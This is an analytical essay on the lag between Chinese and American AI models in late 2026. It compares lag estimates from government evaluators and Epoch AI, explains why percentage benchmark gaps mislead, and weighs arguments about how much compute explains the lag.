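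In November 2026 Álvarez and Barry rebuilt the ECI as a Bayesian model. This gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A Bayesian model produces many plausible sets of scores, each covering all the models. An analyst can count how often a Chinese model beats o3 across those sets, which is more informative than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. Errors that affect both models equally, such as a mistaken estimate of a benchmark's difficulty, largely cancel in the comparison. The same approach could give a range of lags with probabilities instead of a single lag.

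A single capability score can still hide large differences between skills, since a country could match another in one skill and be far behind in a different one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside reconstruction of Epoch's index, separates capability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests.

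The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. Mowshowitz notes that AI companies have stronger models they have not released. If American companies hold their best models back longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag is longer than the measured one.

### What government evaluators found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the lag with its own tests, some of them unpublished. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

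CAISI's next full evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found the June 2026 model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. That lag appears to be two months shorter than V4-Pro's, but some of the difference may come from a change of tests. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro score within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight tests that both evaluations report. The GLM-5.2 results also leave out ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which V4-Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%.

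In cybersecurity, the lag seems to have shortened between 2025 and mid-2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025. UK AISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but the lag was longer on simulated attacks that take many steps. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index (*Data Insights*).

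| Chinese model | Area | Evaluator | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall | CAISI | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | CAISI | 4 months |
| V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much harder long tasks can be for Chinese models than for American ones. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software vulnerabilities, the best American models gained the most serious kind of control over the target in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. The evaluators based K3's overall cyber rating on that second test alone, so the rating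 is very uncertain.

K3's ranking also fell quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives these scores and suggests that a lag of three to six months in September could grow to nine. The 18-point gap is not directly comparable with earlier ones, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat. A reasonable estimate of the lag at the end of 2026 is six to nine months.

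### Why a percentage gap can shrink while the lag stays the same

Reports based on percentages give a very different picture. Stanford's 2026 AI Index said the performance gap had "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The 3% figure is based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

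Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, so they bunch together as models improve. Suppose two countries improve at the same speed, with one six months behind the other. If C − D rises by 2 a year and a is 1, the S-shaped curve gives them the following scores on one benchmark.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Gap in percentage points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 27% | 23 | 6 months |
| After one year | 88% | 73% | 15 | 6 months |
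| After two years | 98% | 95% | 3 | 6 months |

The gap in points falls by seven-eighths even though the follower is still just as far behind in time. On a new and very hard benchmark, both sides start near zero, and the gap in points grows as the leader begins to solve problems.

CAISI's results for V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 show the same effect across benchmarks. On three mathematics tests where both models scored close to the maximum, their scores differed by 0 to 3 points. They differed by 34 points on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, and by 39 points on a set of hard cybersecurity problems.

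CAISI's scale avoids the problem by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Every 400 points on the scale multiplies the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If V4-Pro solved a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93% of the time. If V4-Pro solved it 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 99.8% of the time. The difference in capability is the same in both cases, but the gap in success rates is 43 percentage points in the first and 3 in the second.

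Percentage differences mean even less on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as ECI. A model that scores 152 is 5% below one that scores 160. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 50 instead of 150 and kept the same spacing, the two models would score 52 and 60, and the first would be 13% below the second.

A lag in months is also an imperfect measure of the capability gap, because the rate of progress changes. Since the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, a seven-month lag has represented almost twice as large a difference in capability as before.

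### Heim's argument and the case against it

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the policy researcher Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, even though the United States had roughly ten times as much compute. (A chart in the article gives shares of 77% and 12%, or about six to one.) Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but not as many units or new designs. Likewise, a country with little compute can train a competitive model, but it can't run as many experiments, support as many leading developers or serve as many users. Heim argues that if AI systems do the work of employees, a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many of them.

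Chinese models did not reach the predicted parity on Epoch AI's index. By the end of 2025, none had passed o3, which was then eight months old. But the gap in capability was much smaller than the gap in total compute.

The evidence on experiments supports Heim. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax, and Qian writes that the compute shortage leaves researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas.

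The prediction about the number of developers has done worse. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. CAISI (2025) also noted the growing depth of China's AI sector when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. None of these Chinese companies has led the world on the ECI, so Heim could reply that China still has no developers at the frontier. Even so, many of them have stayed only a few months behind the frontier despite scarce compute.

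Deployment is more complicated than Heim's comparison suggests, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. China's compute shortage limits how much AI Chinese companies can use at home or sell as a service abroad, but it doesn't limit American companies that run Chinese models on American chips.

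Others conclude from the small capability gap that compute matters less than American policymakers assume. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence argues that Chinese developers are finding ways around the chip restrictions, and that their progress casts doubt on whether American supremacy will last. The 3% gap is weak evidence for this because it is a poor measure of the lag. A lag of several months is also weak evidence, because a tenfold compute gap should produce roughly that lag when effective compute grows 14.4x per year, though a lag of one month would be much harder to explain.

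Comparing individual models gives better evidence for Lea's side. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP and scored 147.4 on the ECI. Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, used 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP and scored 145.1. Grok 4 used 119 times as much compute, which the formula converts to a lag of 21 months, but Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind the American frontier when it came out. Grok 4 was probably inefficient, but an error of more than a year for this pair shows that the formula is unreliable for comparing any two individual models.

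The trend over time is also hard to explain by compute alone. On Epoch AI's chosen trend lines, the training-compute gap should grow from 8.4x in January 2025 to 23x in January 2027, and the corresponding lag from 9.6 to 14 months. But measured lags in 2026 have mostly been between four and eight months. Either the compute gap has grown more slowly than predicted, or Chinese developers have offset its growth with better efficiency and distillation.

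If Chinese developers distill American models, their lag would depend on American compute as well as Chinese. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that Heim expects the gap would be larger without distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee goes further and attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, although its report also argues for tougher measures against the practice. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

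Since the autumn, American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation, and the new US rule has restricted remote access to chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. If the lag grows to nine months or more in 2027, that would suggest that Chinese developers had relied on American chips, American models or both. It would be hard to tell which mattered more, because the two restrictions came so close together.

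Heim's position fits the evidence better overall. A country's total compute is a reasonable guide to how many experiments it can run and how much AI it can use, but a poor guide to how many months behind its best model will be.

### What each kind of crossover would support

| Crossover in | Claim it would support | Claim it would not support |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | Chinese developers no longer need extra chips to match a Western cluster's rated speed | China has as much compute, or can make the chips in large numbers |
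| Installed stock | China can run about as much AI work in total, if its chips perform as rated | The leading Chinese developer has as much compute as OpenAI, or a model as good |
| Training compute | A Chinese developer can carry out a training run as large as any elsewhere | The resulting model is as capable, or China can deploy AI as widely |
| Effective compute | The best Chinese model should be about as capable as the best Western one | China has as much capacity for experiments and users |

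A crossover in chip speed would let Chinese developers match Western clusters with fewer chips than they need now. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, which would use more energy and make it harder to divide the work among them. With equally fast chips, 100,000 would be enough in theory, though software and memory could still slow them down.

Because the H100e ignores memory and the links between chips, China could draw level in installed stock and still serve far fewer users.

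GPT-5 shows why equal training compute doesn't guarantee equal capability. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI used 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP to train it, about an eighth as much as xAI used for Grok 4. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored 2.6 points higher. If a Chinese developer had trained a model with as much compute as Grok 4 that summer, China would have caught up in training compute but might not have had the best model.

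Effective compute is the closest of the four measures to capability, but analysts often estimate it from capability. If they infer that a Chinese developer is five times as efficient because its model scores as well as one trained with five times the compute, the two models will have equal effective compute by definition. A crossover estimated this way can't be evidence that the models are equally capable. An independent estimate would have to come from training experiments or from earlier models with known compute. It would also have to account for distillation, which helps a follower less as it nears the frontier.
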